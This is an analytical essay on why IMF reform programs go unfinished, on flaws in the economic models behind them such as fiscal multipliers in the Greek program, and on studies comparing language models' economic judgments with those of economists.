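*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) puts much of the blame for unfinished reforms on the IMF, not only on politics in the borrowing country. Of the 668 programs the IMF approved between 1980 and 2009, 371 stopped at some point over compliance problems, and 241 of those never resumed. *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*, a later article in The Conversation, extends the count to 2015 and reports a similar share, with 291 of 763 programs never resuming.

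Reinsberg and colleagues found that programs with more conditions at the start were more likely to stop permanently, even after accounting for economic shocks and domestic politics. They trace the problem to how the IMF drafts programs. The regional department writes the first version, and specialist departments can then add conditions in their own areas. Regional staff would rather accept the additions than ask senior management to settle a dispute. IMF staff told evaluators that internal incentives "rewarded toughness more than realism." One loan to Indonesia reached 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian later said that nobody had expected the country to fulfill them all.

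Governments sign anyway because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions they miss. Both sides therefore know that some conditions will not be met, but a reader of the published agreement cannot tell which ones.

Other evidence suggests that the number of conditions is not the main problem. Dollar and Svensson found no link between the number of conditions and success. The IMF's evaluators found that compliance fell as programs covered more policy areas, but not as they added conditions. A program that needs the cooperation of six ministries is probably harder to finish than one with many conditions for a willing finance ministry to meet. Romania had 46 structural conditions a year, and its officials told the evaluators that this was not a problem. The IMF may also set more conditions for governments it trusts less, in which case a long list could be a sign of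 trouble rather than a cause of it.

### Lighter terms for political friends

The defense also assumes that the conditions reflected the experts' best judgment of what each country needed. Tim Hirschel-Burns and Marina Zucker-Marques reviewed 21 recent academic studies and the IMF's own research for a policy brief, which Boston University summarizes in *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*. They conclude that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with looser conditions.

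If two countries have the same economic problem but one gets easier terms because of its foreign policy, economics alone cannot justify both sets of terms. Either the favored country's terms were too easy or the other country's were stricter than necessary. A finance minister given thirty conditions cannot know how many of them would still be there if the country had voted differently at the United Nations.

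The underlying economics may still be right. An IMF economist may give both countries the same diagnosis and then lose an argument with the board over how much to demand of one of them. Governments close to the West may also need fewer conditions because they have already adopted more of the recommended policies. The summary does not give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much politics distorted a typical program. But the finding is a good reason to separate an adviser's analysis from the terms of a deal, since political bargaining affects the terms more directly.

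### The trouble with ownership

The lenders responded to poor compliance mainly by emphasizing ownership, which, by the IMF's 2001 definition, requires officials to believe that a program is achievable and in their country's interest. In 13 detailed country studies, the IMF's evaluators later found that programs made the most progress where the government was committed to the reforms, as in Armenia and Colombia. Programs made the least progress where the government had little interest in the reforms, as in Laos, or where outsiders had pushed for the program, as in Kenya.

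But ownership is hard to reconcile with conditions. If a government already wants a policy, the lender has no need to demand it. *Government Ownership of IFI Conditionality Programs*, by Konstantinidis and Reinsberg, credits this puzzle to the economist Allan Drazen. It measures ownership by how close a program is to what the country would have done without it. Suppose a government plans to cut average tariffs from 30 percent to 20. If the program also calls for 20 percent, ownership is complete and the program changes nothing. If it calls for 10 percent, it could change policy, but only by getting the government to do something it would not have chosen.

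A signature is also poor evidence of ownership. In July 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, accepted a bailout from the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, and parliament approved it with 222 of 300 votes. Tsipras said publicly that he did not believe in the agreement but was obliged to implement it.

In the IMF evaluators' sample, governments reversed course in about 6 percent of the areas covered, and in somewhat more than 10 percent of those with the most far-reaching conditions. Reversals were less common than one might expect from critics of conditionality, who argue that reluctant governments take the money and then reverse the reforms. Unwanted reforms were more likely to stall than to be reversed.

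Two things could explain the puzzle. A finance minister who wants lower tariffs may need help against a trade minister who does not. The evaluators found that economic teams sometimes used IMF conditions in this way, but that the reforms lasted only if the ministries that had to carry them out also agreed. A committed government might also want conditions because they could reassure investors that it will not reverse its reforms. But the government's commitment is credible only if breaking it has consequences. Dollar and Svensson point out that the Bank paid out almost all its adjustment loans in full, even when governments did not meet the conditions.

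The official idea of ownership also leaves little room for a government that refuses a policy because it is wrong. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2024), in *Ownership of IMF Conditionality*, see in this idea a "dubious sense of infallibility" about program design. A finance ministry may know, for example, that a new tax will fail because the country has too few inspectors to collect it. Lenders who record every refusal as a lack of ownership will learn little from such objections.

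### Whether unfollowed advice is bad advice

Advice can reasonably be judged separately from the chances that a government will follow it. Economists know more about tariffs than about parliamentary politics, and a minister can get political advice elsewhere. If advisers recommend only what politicians will accept, the public may not hear that a better policy exists. Political limits also change, so a recommendation that one government ignores may be useful to the next, but only if advisers stated it honestly.

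That argument works for a report that a government is free to ignore, but less well for a program, because a program that fails halfway can leave a country worse off than if it had never started. Suppose an ambitious package would raise annual growth by 2 percentage points if the government finished it but lower growth by 1 point if it gave up midway. A modest package would add 1 point if finished and do nothing if abandoned. If the chance of finishing is 40 percent for the ambitious package and 80 percent for the modest one, the ambitious package would add 0.2 points on average and the modest one 0.8. The ambitious package would be the better choice only if its chance of being finished were above 60 percent. An economist who assumed that the government would finish either package would wrongly recommend the ambitious one.

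The lenders could have made a rough estimate of these chances. Anyone could have known how long Zambia's government had been in power and that it was unelected. But as Best describes, in the 1980s the IMF and World Bank treated domestic politics as outside their expertise. Directors from developing countries raised political constraints, but the institutions rarely accounted for them in policy. Staff also had little reason to worry about failure. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who observed that most people responsible for a project would have changed jobs before anyone evaluated it.

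If a drought or a coup derails a reasonable program, the advice may still have been good. But if the failure was predictable, the advisers made a forecasting error, just as if they had got the growth rate wrong. To avoid this error, they can still recommend the policy they think is best, but also estimate the chance that the government will carry it out and explain what would happen if it stopped halfway. Dollar and Svensson say that staff do more good by working out the details of reforms a government already intends than by pressing it to adopt reforms with no political support.

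A government judging an adviser, whether an IMF mission or a language model, should look at what happened after all of the adviser's recommendations, including those that earlier governments abandoned.

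## Errors in the models behind the advice

A government can follow advice exactly and still do badly if the advice rests on a wrong economic model. Staff at the IMF and the World Bank relied on a few simple models to estimate how much credit a country could safely create, how much aid it needed, and how much budget cuts would hurt it. Economists have since compared the predictions of several of these models with what happened.

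### How the IMF sets a credit ceiling

The IMF's basic method for designing programs, financial programming, rests on a model that its economist Jacques Polak published in 1957. The IMF was still using it fifty years later, which the economist Ben Fine, in *In Praise of Polak, But Fifty Years Is Enough*, called remarkable. Polak (1997), in *The IMF Monetary Model*, sets it out in four equations:

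1. When national income rises, people want to hold more money. The increase is a fixed fraction, k, of the rise in income.
2. Imports are a fixed fraction, m, of income.
3. The money supply grows by the increase in the country's foreign reserves plus the increase in domestic bank credit.
4. Reserves change by the value of exports, minus imports, plus capital flowing in from abroad.

Equations 3 and 4 are true by definition. Equations 1 and 2 describe how people behave, so they can be wrong.

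To set a ceiling on credit, staff need a forecast of income and a target for reserves. Suppose k, the ratio of money to income, is 0.25, staff expect income to rise by 100, and they want reserves to rise by 10. People will want to hold 25 more in money. Higher reserves will supply 10 of that, so the ceiling on new bank credit is 15.

Suppose income rises by only 40. People want to hold only 10 more in money, but the banks have still created 15 in credit. People spend the extra 5 abroad, and the central bank has to pay for it out of its reserves, which fall by 5 instead of rising by 10 even though the government kept to its ceiling. The growth forecast, which was too high by 60, accounts for the entire shortfall of 15. Because the IMF normally sets a minimum for reserves as well as a ceiling on credit, this government could break the terms of its program through no fault of its own.

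The full model explains why the IMF cared so much about credit. Suppose k and m are both 0.25 and banks lend an extra 10, once. Income is 20 higher in the first year, so imports are 5 higher and reserves fall by 5. In the second year income is 10 higher and reserves fall by another 2.5, and the effect halves each year after that. The losses eventually add up to 10, so the country loses a dollar of reserves for every dollar of extra credit.

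Polak had good reasons to keep the model simple. In the 1950s many IMF members had no reliable figures for national income, let alone a statistical model of their economies, but most had banking and trade data. The model also focused on credit, which governments could control.

Polak acknowledged that his model has no interest rate and takes capital flows as given, although investors move money in response to interest rates and expected devaluations. The model also treats k, the ratio of money to income, as fixed. But when a country ends a period of high inflation, people want to hold more of its currency, and a government that refuses to let the money supply grow will depress the economy needlessly. Polak says Brazil learned this in 1994. He thought adding the missing equations would be easy but estimating the numbers in them would be impossible, so the IMF fell back on "ad hoc instruments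 that seemed plausible in the circumstances."

IMF staff also never tried to build trade opening, privatization or labor market reform into the Fund's central model, because they could not put these policies into equations. The model therefore could not predict the effects of the IMF's structural conditions.

### The financing gap

For medium-term growth, the IMF and the World Bank used a formula from the 1940s named after the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. It multiplies a target growth rate by the investment supposedly needed to produce one extra unit of output. If that ratio is 3.5 and the target is 7 percent, the country must invest 24.5 percent of its GDP. If domestic saving and private lenders can supply only 14.5 percent, there is a "financing gap" of 10 percent of GDP for aid to fill.

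Polak found it curious that both institutions still used such formulas, which left out what they themselves considered most important for growth, such as realistic prices and openness to trade. According to Easterly's *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (1999), Domar's 1946 article was about recessions in the United States, not about poor countries. Academic economists had largely abandoned the model by the 1980s, but more than 90 percent of the World Bank's country economists still used some version of it in the 1990s. The IMF was also teaching it to officials from developing countries, so a ministry that checked the lenders' figures might well have used the same formula.

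Easterly tested the two claims that the method depends on. One is that each dollar of aid adds at least a dollar to investment. In data on 88 countries from 1965 to 1995, this held in six, two of which, Hong Kong and China, received almost no aid. In 36 countries, investment was significantly lower when aid was higher.

The other claim is that growth rises in proportion to the previous year's investment. Among 138 countries, only Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia showed this relationship clearly and with a plausible ratio. Tunisia was the only country that passed both tests, and with so many countries tested, one could easily pass by chance.

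Defenders of the model replied that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient. Easterly therefore looked at years when countries grew by 7 percent or more. About nine-tenths of these booms happened without the investment the model required at the usual ratio of 3.5.

These tests have limits. A drought can reduce investment and attract aid in the same year, which would make aid look useless even if it helped. Easterly accepts this and says he was testing only whether aid and investment moved together as the lenders expected, not whether aid works. Growth also varies so much from year to year that a real relationship could be hard to detect in a single country. He does not dispute that countries that invest more tend to grow faster in the long run. But the lenders used the formula to make projections a few years ahead, and it was nearly worthless for that. If the formula had been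 right, the aid Zambia received would have made it an industrialized country by the 1990s. Instead, it was one of the poorest countries in the world.

Easterly suggests several reasons why the model survived. It gave aid agencies a quick and easy estimate of how much aid a country "needed," which they found useful. Economists who used it were doing what everyone else did, and anyone who built a better model would do all the work and get little of the benefit. Academic economists earned no credit for testing a model they considered dead. Easterly had been on the team that extended the Bank's version in the early 1990s.

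### Budget cuts and forecast errors

The fiscal multiplier has a more direct effect on how much harm a program does. If a government cuts spending by 5 percent of GDP, output falls by 2.5 percent with a multiplier of 0.5 and by 7.5 percent with a multiplier of 1.5.

A high multiplier also makes it harder to reduce the deficit, because tax revenue falls when the economy shrinks. Suppose the budget loses 40 cents for every dollar of lost output. The cut of 5 percent of GDP then reduces the deficit by 4 percent of GDP if the multiplier is 0.5, but by only 2 percent if it is 1.5. In the second case, a government that insisted on the full 4 percent would have to cut spending by 10 percent of GDP, and output would fall by 15 percent.

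Forecasters rarely state the multiplier they are using, so it is hard to check directly. IMF economists Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh checked it indirectly in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). They took the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and calculated how far each country's growth in 2010 and 2011 differed from the forecast. They then ran a regression to see whether these errors were related to the budget cuts each country had planned.

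If the forecasters had the right multiplier, they would already have subtracted the right amount of growth for the planned cuts, which they knew about. Countries would still do better or worse than forecast, but for reasons unrelated to the size of their cuts. If forecasters assumed a multiplier of 0.5 when it was really 1.5, a country cutting 1 percent of GDP would do 1 point worse than forecast and a country cutting 5 percent would do 5 points worse, giving a regression coefficient of −1.

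The actual coefficient was −1.095, and planned cuts accounted for about half of the variation in forecast errors. Pre-crisis studies had mostly put the multiplier near 0.5. If the forecasters had assumed a similar value, the true multiplier early in the crisis was well above 1.

There were good reasons to expect unusually high multipliers in 2010. Central banks normally soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates were already close to zero. Many households and firms could not borrow, so they spent less as soon as their incomes fell. For 1997 to 2008, Blanchard and Leigh found almost no relationship between planned budget changes and forecast errors. A multiplier of about 0.5 seems to have worked in normal times but been too low once conditions changed, so more data from normal times would only have made forecasters more confident in it.

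The result holds without the extreme cases that critics suspected were driving it. When Germany and Greece, which had the largest planned policy changes, are excluded, the coefficient shrinks to −0.78 but remains statistically significant. Cuts beyond what governments had planned do not appear to explain the result either, since governments with bigger plans did not overrun them by more. The result also barely changed when Blanchard and Leigh accounted for government debt, banking trouble, or the price of insurance against a government default.

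The result is weaker outside Europe. In a wider group of advanced economies the coefficient was −0.54 and not statistically significant, although two outliers strongly affected the estimate. One was New Zealand, where an earthquake struck after the forecast. For 14 emerging economies the coefficient was almost exactly zero. Blanchard and Leigh caution that this group is very small, but their findings are poor evidence that the IMF used the wrong multiplier in Africa or Latin America in the 1980s. They also warn against concluding that governments should not have cut their deficits at all, since the short-run loss of output is only one consideration.

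CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015. Its estimate for 2010–11 was even larger, at −1.3, but the relationship had disappeared by 2013–15. CPB could not tell whether forecasters had learned from their mistake or multipliers had fallen as the crisis eased.

### Greece

Polak pointed out in 1997 that his model was of little use for countries in a monetary union, which have no money supply of their own to control. These countries can influence demand only through the government's budget. He wondered whether the IMF would one day have to apply this lesson to a member of the future euro area.

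It did in May 2010, when Greece could no longer borrow from private investors. European governments and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion, of which €30 billion came from the IMF. Greece could not devalue, so the program relied on large budget cuts, lower wages and structural reforms. An evaluation by IMF staff, the IMF's *Greece* (2013), compares the original projections with the outcome:

| | Projected | Actual |
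|---|---|---|
| Change in output, 2009 to 2012 | −5.5% | −17% |
| Unemployment rate in 2012 | 15% | 25% |

The program for Greece initially assumed a fiscal multiplier of only 0.5. Staff knew that the country traded relatively little and had no exchange rate of its own to adjust, which were both reasons to expect a higher one. Later versions of the program used a multiplier twice as large.

Greece tightened its budget by about 13 percent of GDP in two years, after adjusting for the recession. By a rough calculation, raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 would have added about 6.5 points to the expected fall in output, a little more than half of the 11.5 points by which the forecast underestimated it. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 would have added about 13 points, more than the entire error.

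But the multiplier was probably only one of several problems. The IMF's evaluation also cites political turmoil, talk of Greece leaving the euro, and reforms that did not produce the expected growth. Greek statistics were unreliable too, and the estimate of the 2009 deficit rose from 12.5 to 15.5 percent of GDP within about a year. Private forecasters were no better than the IMF. In May 2010 they expected output to fall by 1.6 percent in 2011, while the program projected 2.6 percent.

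The recession then made the budget targets harder to reach, as in the example above. The government introduced further cuts and tax increases in 2011, and the lenders did not relax the targets until that December. The IMF's evaluators argue that slower cuts would have required more money than Europe was willing to lend, and that a default would have forced even faster cuts. A deep recession was probably unavoidable in 2010. Still, a more accurate forecast would have strengthened the case for writing down Greece's debt at the start, which the evaluators concede would have been better for Greece.

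### Growth optimism

The Greek forecast was unusually bad, but like most growth forecasts for IMF programs, it was too optimistic. The table shows how far growth fell short of the original projections in programs approved between 2008 and 2019. The figures come from *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs*, a chapter of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2021 evaluation, and are in percentage points of annual growth, except in the last row.

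| | Loans on ordinary terms | Cheap loans to poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Median shortfall in the first year | 1.5 | Close to zero |
| Median shortfall later on | 1.1 on average, three to five years after the first year | 1.8, three years after the first year |
| Average shortfall during the program | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Programs that fell short by more than half a point a year | 58% | 42% |

Because these errors add up, a country that grows 1.3 percentage points a year less than expected for three years ends up with an economy about 4 percent smaller than its budget assumed. In poor countries the forecasts looked fine at first and got worse later, so a government judging the IMF by the first year would have trusted it too much.

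According to the IMF's 2018 review of conditionality, as summarized by the evaluators, short-run growth forecasts were too optimistic by slightly more than 1 percentage point. About a quarter of that error came from underestimating how much reducing budget and external deficits would slow growth. Another quarter came from wrong forecasts of economic conditions abroad, so the two causes together explain about half of the error.

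*Cross-Country Analysis of Program Design and Growth Outcomes* (Kim, Atsebi and colleagues, 2021), a background study for the evaluation, applied a version of Blanchard and Leigh's test to 75 countries. In ordinary loan programs outside major crises, growth forecasts were too high by about an extra half a point for each additional 1 percent of GDP in planned budget tightening. Mistakes about the effects of budget policy explained more than a quarter of the variation in forecast errors in these programs, but very little in crisis programs or in those for poor countries.

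Oddly, the problem did not show up in crisis programs, which had the largest cuts. The evaluators suggest that big cuts may have reassured investors, offsetting some of the damage. Kim and colleagues mention a less comforting explanation. In crisis programs and in poor countries, the most ambitious budget plans tended to fall furthest short. If a government plans to cut 4 percent of GDP but cuts only 2, the economy will suffer less than it would have from the full cut, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was. True multipliers in those programs could therefore have been higher than the estimates imply.

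Forecasters may also have paid too little attention to financial markets. CPB reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributed its own forecast errors more to assuming that the euro crisis would fade and government borrowing costs would fall than to the mistake Blanchard and Leigh identified. Greek bond prices showed from the start that investors doubted the program would work. But it is hard to forecast growth from bond prices, and private forecasters who could see the same prices were even more optimistic than the IMF.

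### Projections that justify the loan

Some growth forecasts were too high because the people negotiating them wanted them to be. A government can win support for painful cuts more easily if it can promise a quick recovery. IMF staff are also tempted to forecast high growth, because it makes the budget easier to balance on paper and makes the debt look easier to repay.

In Latvia in 2008, staff expected output to fall by 6 to 8 percent the following year. The government thought this was too gloomy, so the program was based on a fall of 5 percent. Output fell by 14 percent. Bargaining added 1 to 3 percentage points to the 9-point error, but the staff's own forecast would still have been 6 to 8 points too optimistic. In Jamaica, staff told the evaluators that their medium-term forecasts were probably too optimistic, but that lower ones would have made it hard to win support for the program.

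The IMF's lending rules add to the pressure. For very large loans, staff had to find a high probability that the borrower's debt was sustainable, and for Greece they could not. The IMF changed the rule to allow an exception when a crisis threatened other countries. The program's main projection still had to show that Greece could manage its debt, and it did so partly by including a rapid recovery from 2012.

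The source of that recovery was unclear. Greece needed to become 20 to 30 percent more competitive, mostly through lower wages and higher productivity, but the projections implied only about a 3 percent improvement by 2013. Projecting a faster fall in prices would have made the debt look worse, since debts stay the same when prices and incomes fall. The staff calculated that 3 percent more deflation would push debt to 175 percent of GDP. They published this and other warnings alongside the main projection, so a careful reader could have seen how fragile it was.

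The IMF can reply that its projections estimate what would happen if governments carried out the whole program, rather than predict what will happen. On this view, growth would fall short of the projections whenever a government abandoned its reforms, even if the model were perfect.

Incomplete implementation can explain some of the shortfall, since Greece's projected recovery depended partly on reforms that stalled. But Greece cut its deficit before interest payments by slightly more than its target in 2010–11, and output still collapsed. In the non-crisis programs that Kim and colleagues studied, budgets turned out about as planned on average, and larger planned adjustments did not fall further short, so they attribute the forecast errors in those programs mainly to the multiplier. The IMF's forecasts have also tended to be too optimistic for countries without programs, particularly outside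 the advanced economies, and failure to carry out a program cannot explain those errors.

A finance minister writing a budget needs to know what is likely to happen. If growth will be 4 percent with full implementation and 1 percent without it, and the chance of full implementation is 40 percent, the minister should plan for about 2.2 percent. The IMF could have estimated that chance from its own records of how often governments missed their conditions.

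### Whether the errors were corrected

The IMF corrected some of its errors. It published Blanchard and Leigh's findings, including the data, and doubled the multiplier in the Greek program. The error disappeared in CPB's later data, which is at least consistent with forecasters having learned something.

The record inside loan programs is less encouraging. An internal review in 2011 found no overall bias in growth projections, but the 2018 review found a bias of more than a percentage point and recommended that staff check more carefully whether their projections were realistic. The 2021 evaluation confirmed the bias, but nearly all the programs it studied were designed before that recommendation, so it cannot show whether the recommendation helped. In 2026 the IMF was again proposing to make its programs more realistic.

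Kim and colleagues also looked at how forecasts changed during a program. Staff lowered their growth projections as bad news came in, and the new projections were more accurate, as expected of forecasts made closer to the event. But in programs with ordinary loans, the multipliers implied by the updated projections were less accurate than the original ones. Staff seem to have often corrected the growth figure without correcting the relationship that had produced it. In programs for poor countries, the updated multipliers were more realistic.

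The evaluators argue that designing programs that raise growth to the projected level matters more than lowering the projections. Both would help, but a ministry can discount an optimistic forecast immediately, while better program design may take years to show results.

### Why more forecasts do not fix a wrong model

Random events such as earthquakes and good harvests push growth above or below the forecast, but the resulting errors tend to cancel out over many forecasts. Errors from a misspecified model do not, because they are all in the same direction under the same conditions.

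If every adviser's growth forecast is too high by 1.3 points and also has its own random error, typically about 2 points, a single forecast will typically miss by about 2.4 points. Averaging 25 forecasts reduces the typical miss to about 1.4 points, but averaging more can't bring it below 1.3. Something like this happened in 2010. Blanchard and Leigh repeated their test on forecasts from the European Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private firm, which had all underestimated the effect of budget cuts. The coefficients ranged from −0.4 to −1.1, so a government that consulted all four forecasters would have reduced the error somewhat but not eliminated it.

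A government that knows IMF projections run a constant 1.3 points too high can subtract 1.3 points. A wrong multiplier is harder to correct for because the error depends on the policy. Across Blanchard and Leigh's 26 countries, growth was about 0.2 points higher than forecast on average, so anyone who checked only the average would have found nothing wrong. But the forecasts were too low for countries that planned small cuts or none, and too high for those that planned large ones, which had the most at stake.

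In 2010, the right correction to a growth forecast was to subtract about one more percentage point for every additional 1 percent of GDP in planned cuts. The same correction would have been a mistake in 2005, when the usual multiplier still worked. To learn which situation it is in, a finance ministry has to ask what conditions the adviser's numbers come from and whether those conditions still hold. Collecting more forecasts won't answer that. According to the IMF's evaluation of the Greek program, the staff who designed it seem not to have fully appreciated that budget cuts do more damage when households cannot borrow and the central bank cannot offset their effect.

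## Whether AI economic judgment repeats the expert consensus

There are good reasons to worry that a language model would have shared the forecasters' mistake about budget cuts in 2010, and so could not have corrected it.

### How a model could inherit assumptions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The economics in that collection comes from textbooks, journals, newspaper columns and IMF reports. If most of these give a fiscal multiplier near 0.5, the model will tend to give a similar figure. It can also pick up assumptions that many authors relied on but none defended. Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. Raters who can't check an answer may prefer the one that sounds most like an expert's, which would pull the model further toward the usual view.

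A language model can depart from the expert consensus in several ways. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and work through a task in many steps, can analyze data and find that the usual number is wrong. A model can also reason from the facts of a case, as forecasters could have done in 2010 by considering how near-zero interest rates would change the effect of budget cuts. Its training text also includes a great deal from outside economics, including medical research, history and local journalism.

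These routes probably work better for some subjects than others. Zampa, of the Geneva Graduate Institute, found that AI research agents do better in areas where much has already been published. If that is right, they will be least useful to a small economy that few people have studied.

### Fifteen models and a panel of leading economists

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI models and economists. It uses polls from the Clark Center for Global Markets, in which prominent academic economists rate their agreement with statements about policy on a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," and their confidence from 1 to 10. The data cover 885 propositions and 45,983 answers from 179 economists between 2011 and January 2026. Gürdal and Torul gave the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and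 DeepSeek, and counted a match when a model chose the economists' most common answer.

Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the panel's most common answer 64.6 percent of the time, the highest rate of any model, and xAI's Grok 4.1 had the lowest, at 45.2 percent. The economists on the panel gave that answer only 52.4 percent of the time, so 13 of the 15 models matched it more often than the average panelist did. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common answer 96.6 percent of the time, although this measure is generous, because "uncertain" is one step from both "agree" and "disagree."

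The instructions explain some of this agreement. Each model was told to answer as "an expert academic economist," which amounts to asking for the profession's view. A government that asked the same model for the best policy might get a different answer.

The models did worse on questions that divided the economists, which are the questions on which a minister most needs advice. The models' errors also grew in later years, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. The worse performance on contested questions is partly unavoidable, because the economists also matched one another less often on them. If 40 percent of the panel chooses "agree" and 35 percent chooses "uncertain," the most common answer is a poor guide.

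Gürdal and Torul also tested whether two older models were recalling answers from their training text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error jumped by 0.2 steps on questions written just after its training data ended, which suggests it had relied partly on memory. Claude 3 Haiku showed no such jump.

None of these tests can show whether an answer was correct. Gürdal and Torul left extended reasoning off except in two DeepSeek models that use it by default. One of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, matched the economists only 51.6 percent of the time. Its reasoning may have led to worse answers than the economists' or to better ones, and a benchmark based on economists' votes counts both as errors. Several of the companies have since released stronger models, so the exact scores are out of date.

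The panel is also an odd standard for the countries that borrowed from the IMF. Its members work mostly at American and European universities, and only 30 of the 885 propositions were mainly about economic development. All 15 models agreed more often with the American panelists than with the European ones.

### Confidence

The models reported an average confidence of 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Most of the models also matched the usual answer more often than the economists did, so their higher confidence alone does not make them overconfident. The table compares confidence, converted to percent, with how often each one matched the usual answer.

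| | Average confidence | Matched the usual answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 20.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 38.9 |

Gürdal and Torul also used a finer measure, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and match rate across the groups. On this measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists. But the comparison is unfair to the economists, because the measure counts anyone who is sure of a minority view as overconfident, even if that view is right, and the most confident panelists tended to hold minority views.

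A bigger problem for a government is that the models' confidence ratings were barely different for good and bad answers. No model's average confidence differed by more than 0.57 points out of 10 between answers that matched and answers that did not. On some of the most contested topics in finance and macroeconomics, match rates fell below 40 percent while confidence stayed high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave noticeably lower ratings when economists disagreed, while Grok 4.1's ratings hardly changed. A ministry given a forecast marked "8 out of 10" would therefore learn very little from the rating until it had checked that model's ratings against past results.

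### Which way the answers lean

Gürdal and Torul also compared how often each model agreed with different economists on the same question. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed more often with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favor markets, than with panelists from universities outside either camp. But four of the five main models also agreed more often with economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, who tend to favor more government intervention, than with the outside panelists. Ten of the 15 models agreed more often with the market-oriented camp than with the interventionist one. Among the five main models, the largest gap in favor of the market-oriented camp was 1.9 percentage points, so any lean toward markets is slight.

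The models' written reasons leaned the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution and Daron Acemoglu of MIT. On the 346 questions where the imitations clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to Acemoglu's side. This is weak evidence because it depends on how well one language model can imitate two economists.

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, found a clearer lean to the left with a different method. In each trial, GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, played a minister or central banker and scored a policy from 0 to 100. The prompt specified what the policy would do to growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, pollution and the risk of bank trouble. Each outcome had two possible values, giving 128 combinations for each of five policies. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times.

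Higher unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points. More pollution or inequality lowered it by about 14 points each, bank trouble by 13, debt by 9 and inflation by 7. Faster growth raised it by only 3 points. When four other models were tested on a fiscal stimulus, their scores also changed most with unemployment and little with growth.

Growth may affect these models' scores more than Chupilkin's results suggest. In the scenarios, the policy always raised growth, by either half a percentage point or two points, while the other outcomes ranged from good to bad. A policy that caused a recession might have scored much lower. Chupilkin also did not ask economists to score the same policies, so the experiment cannot show that the models are to the left of the profession.

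Even so, both studies could be right, because beliefs about a policy's effects are separate from preferences about those effects. A finance minister can agree with Chicago economists that cutting tariffs raises growth and still reject the cut because it would eliminate jobs. Chupilkin supplied the outcomes, so only preferences could affect the score. The Clark Center's propositions involve both beliefs and preferences, and many are mainly about what a policy would do.

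In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs about effects more directly by asking 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduced hiring. For 878 of these findings, supporters of markets and of intervention would expect different results, and one side was right. The models were correct 70.3 percent of the time when the interventionist expectation was right and 59.8 percent when the market-oriented one was.

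This gap exaggerates the models' lean toward intervention. The interventionist side was right in 57.7 percent of the cases. Someone who knew only that, and guessed "intervention" at random 57.7 percent of the time, would be right in 57.7 percent of the interventionist cases and 42.3 percent of the others. That gap is even larger, though the guesser has no bias. Comparing mistakes toward intervention with mistakes away from it is more informative, because the random guesser would make both equally often. Mistakes toward intervention outnumbered the opposite kind by about 2 percent of all errors in the closed models and 7 percent in the open ones. Most models therefore lean slightly toward intervention, but much less than the headline gap suggests.

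These results also fit Gürdal and Torul's better than they first appear to. The gap in accuracy was about 20 points for health care but 1 point for trade, and international economics was the largest subject in the Clark Center's polls. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which leaned furthest toward the market-oriented economists among Gürdal and Torul's main models, was also one of the few models that did slightly better when the market-oriented expectation was right.

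Some of the lean seems to come from the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that models without this tuning also made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, but the skew was generally milder. A government can partly protect itself by asking a model for a policy's likely effects and then deciding for itself how much each one matters.

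### AI and economists with the same data

An AI agent with a dataset may find something new, while a model that answers in two sentences can only draw on what it absorbed in training. In 2026 the economist Serafin Grundl compared three AI systems with 146 teams of human researchers. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), they all estimated how DACA, an American program for immigrants who had arrived as children, affected full-time work. They did this three times, first designing the study almost as they liked, then following a set design, and finally following a set design with a cleaned dataset.

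The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* reports that the AI systems and the humans generally reached similar median estimates, but the human estimates had wider tails. Three AI reviewers then ranked 300 sets of submissions, and all three put the humans last on average. Two of the reviewers were also contestants, but the third, Google's Gemini, was not, so models favoring their own work cannot fully explain the ranking. The reviewers could still all favor the way AI systems write up a study.

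Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, had GPT-5.2 test six hypotheses about trading in European stock index futures, as 164 human teams had already done. The model used a narrower range of methods than the humans, and its estimates varied less. It almost never used daily data, though many of the humans did. It also rarely removed unusual observations, perhaps partly because the data were confidential and it had to write its programs from a description of them. On the more complicated questions, its estimates differed systematically from the humans', mainly because it used a different statistical model to measure trends. Huang and colleagues take no position on which estimates were better.

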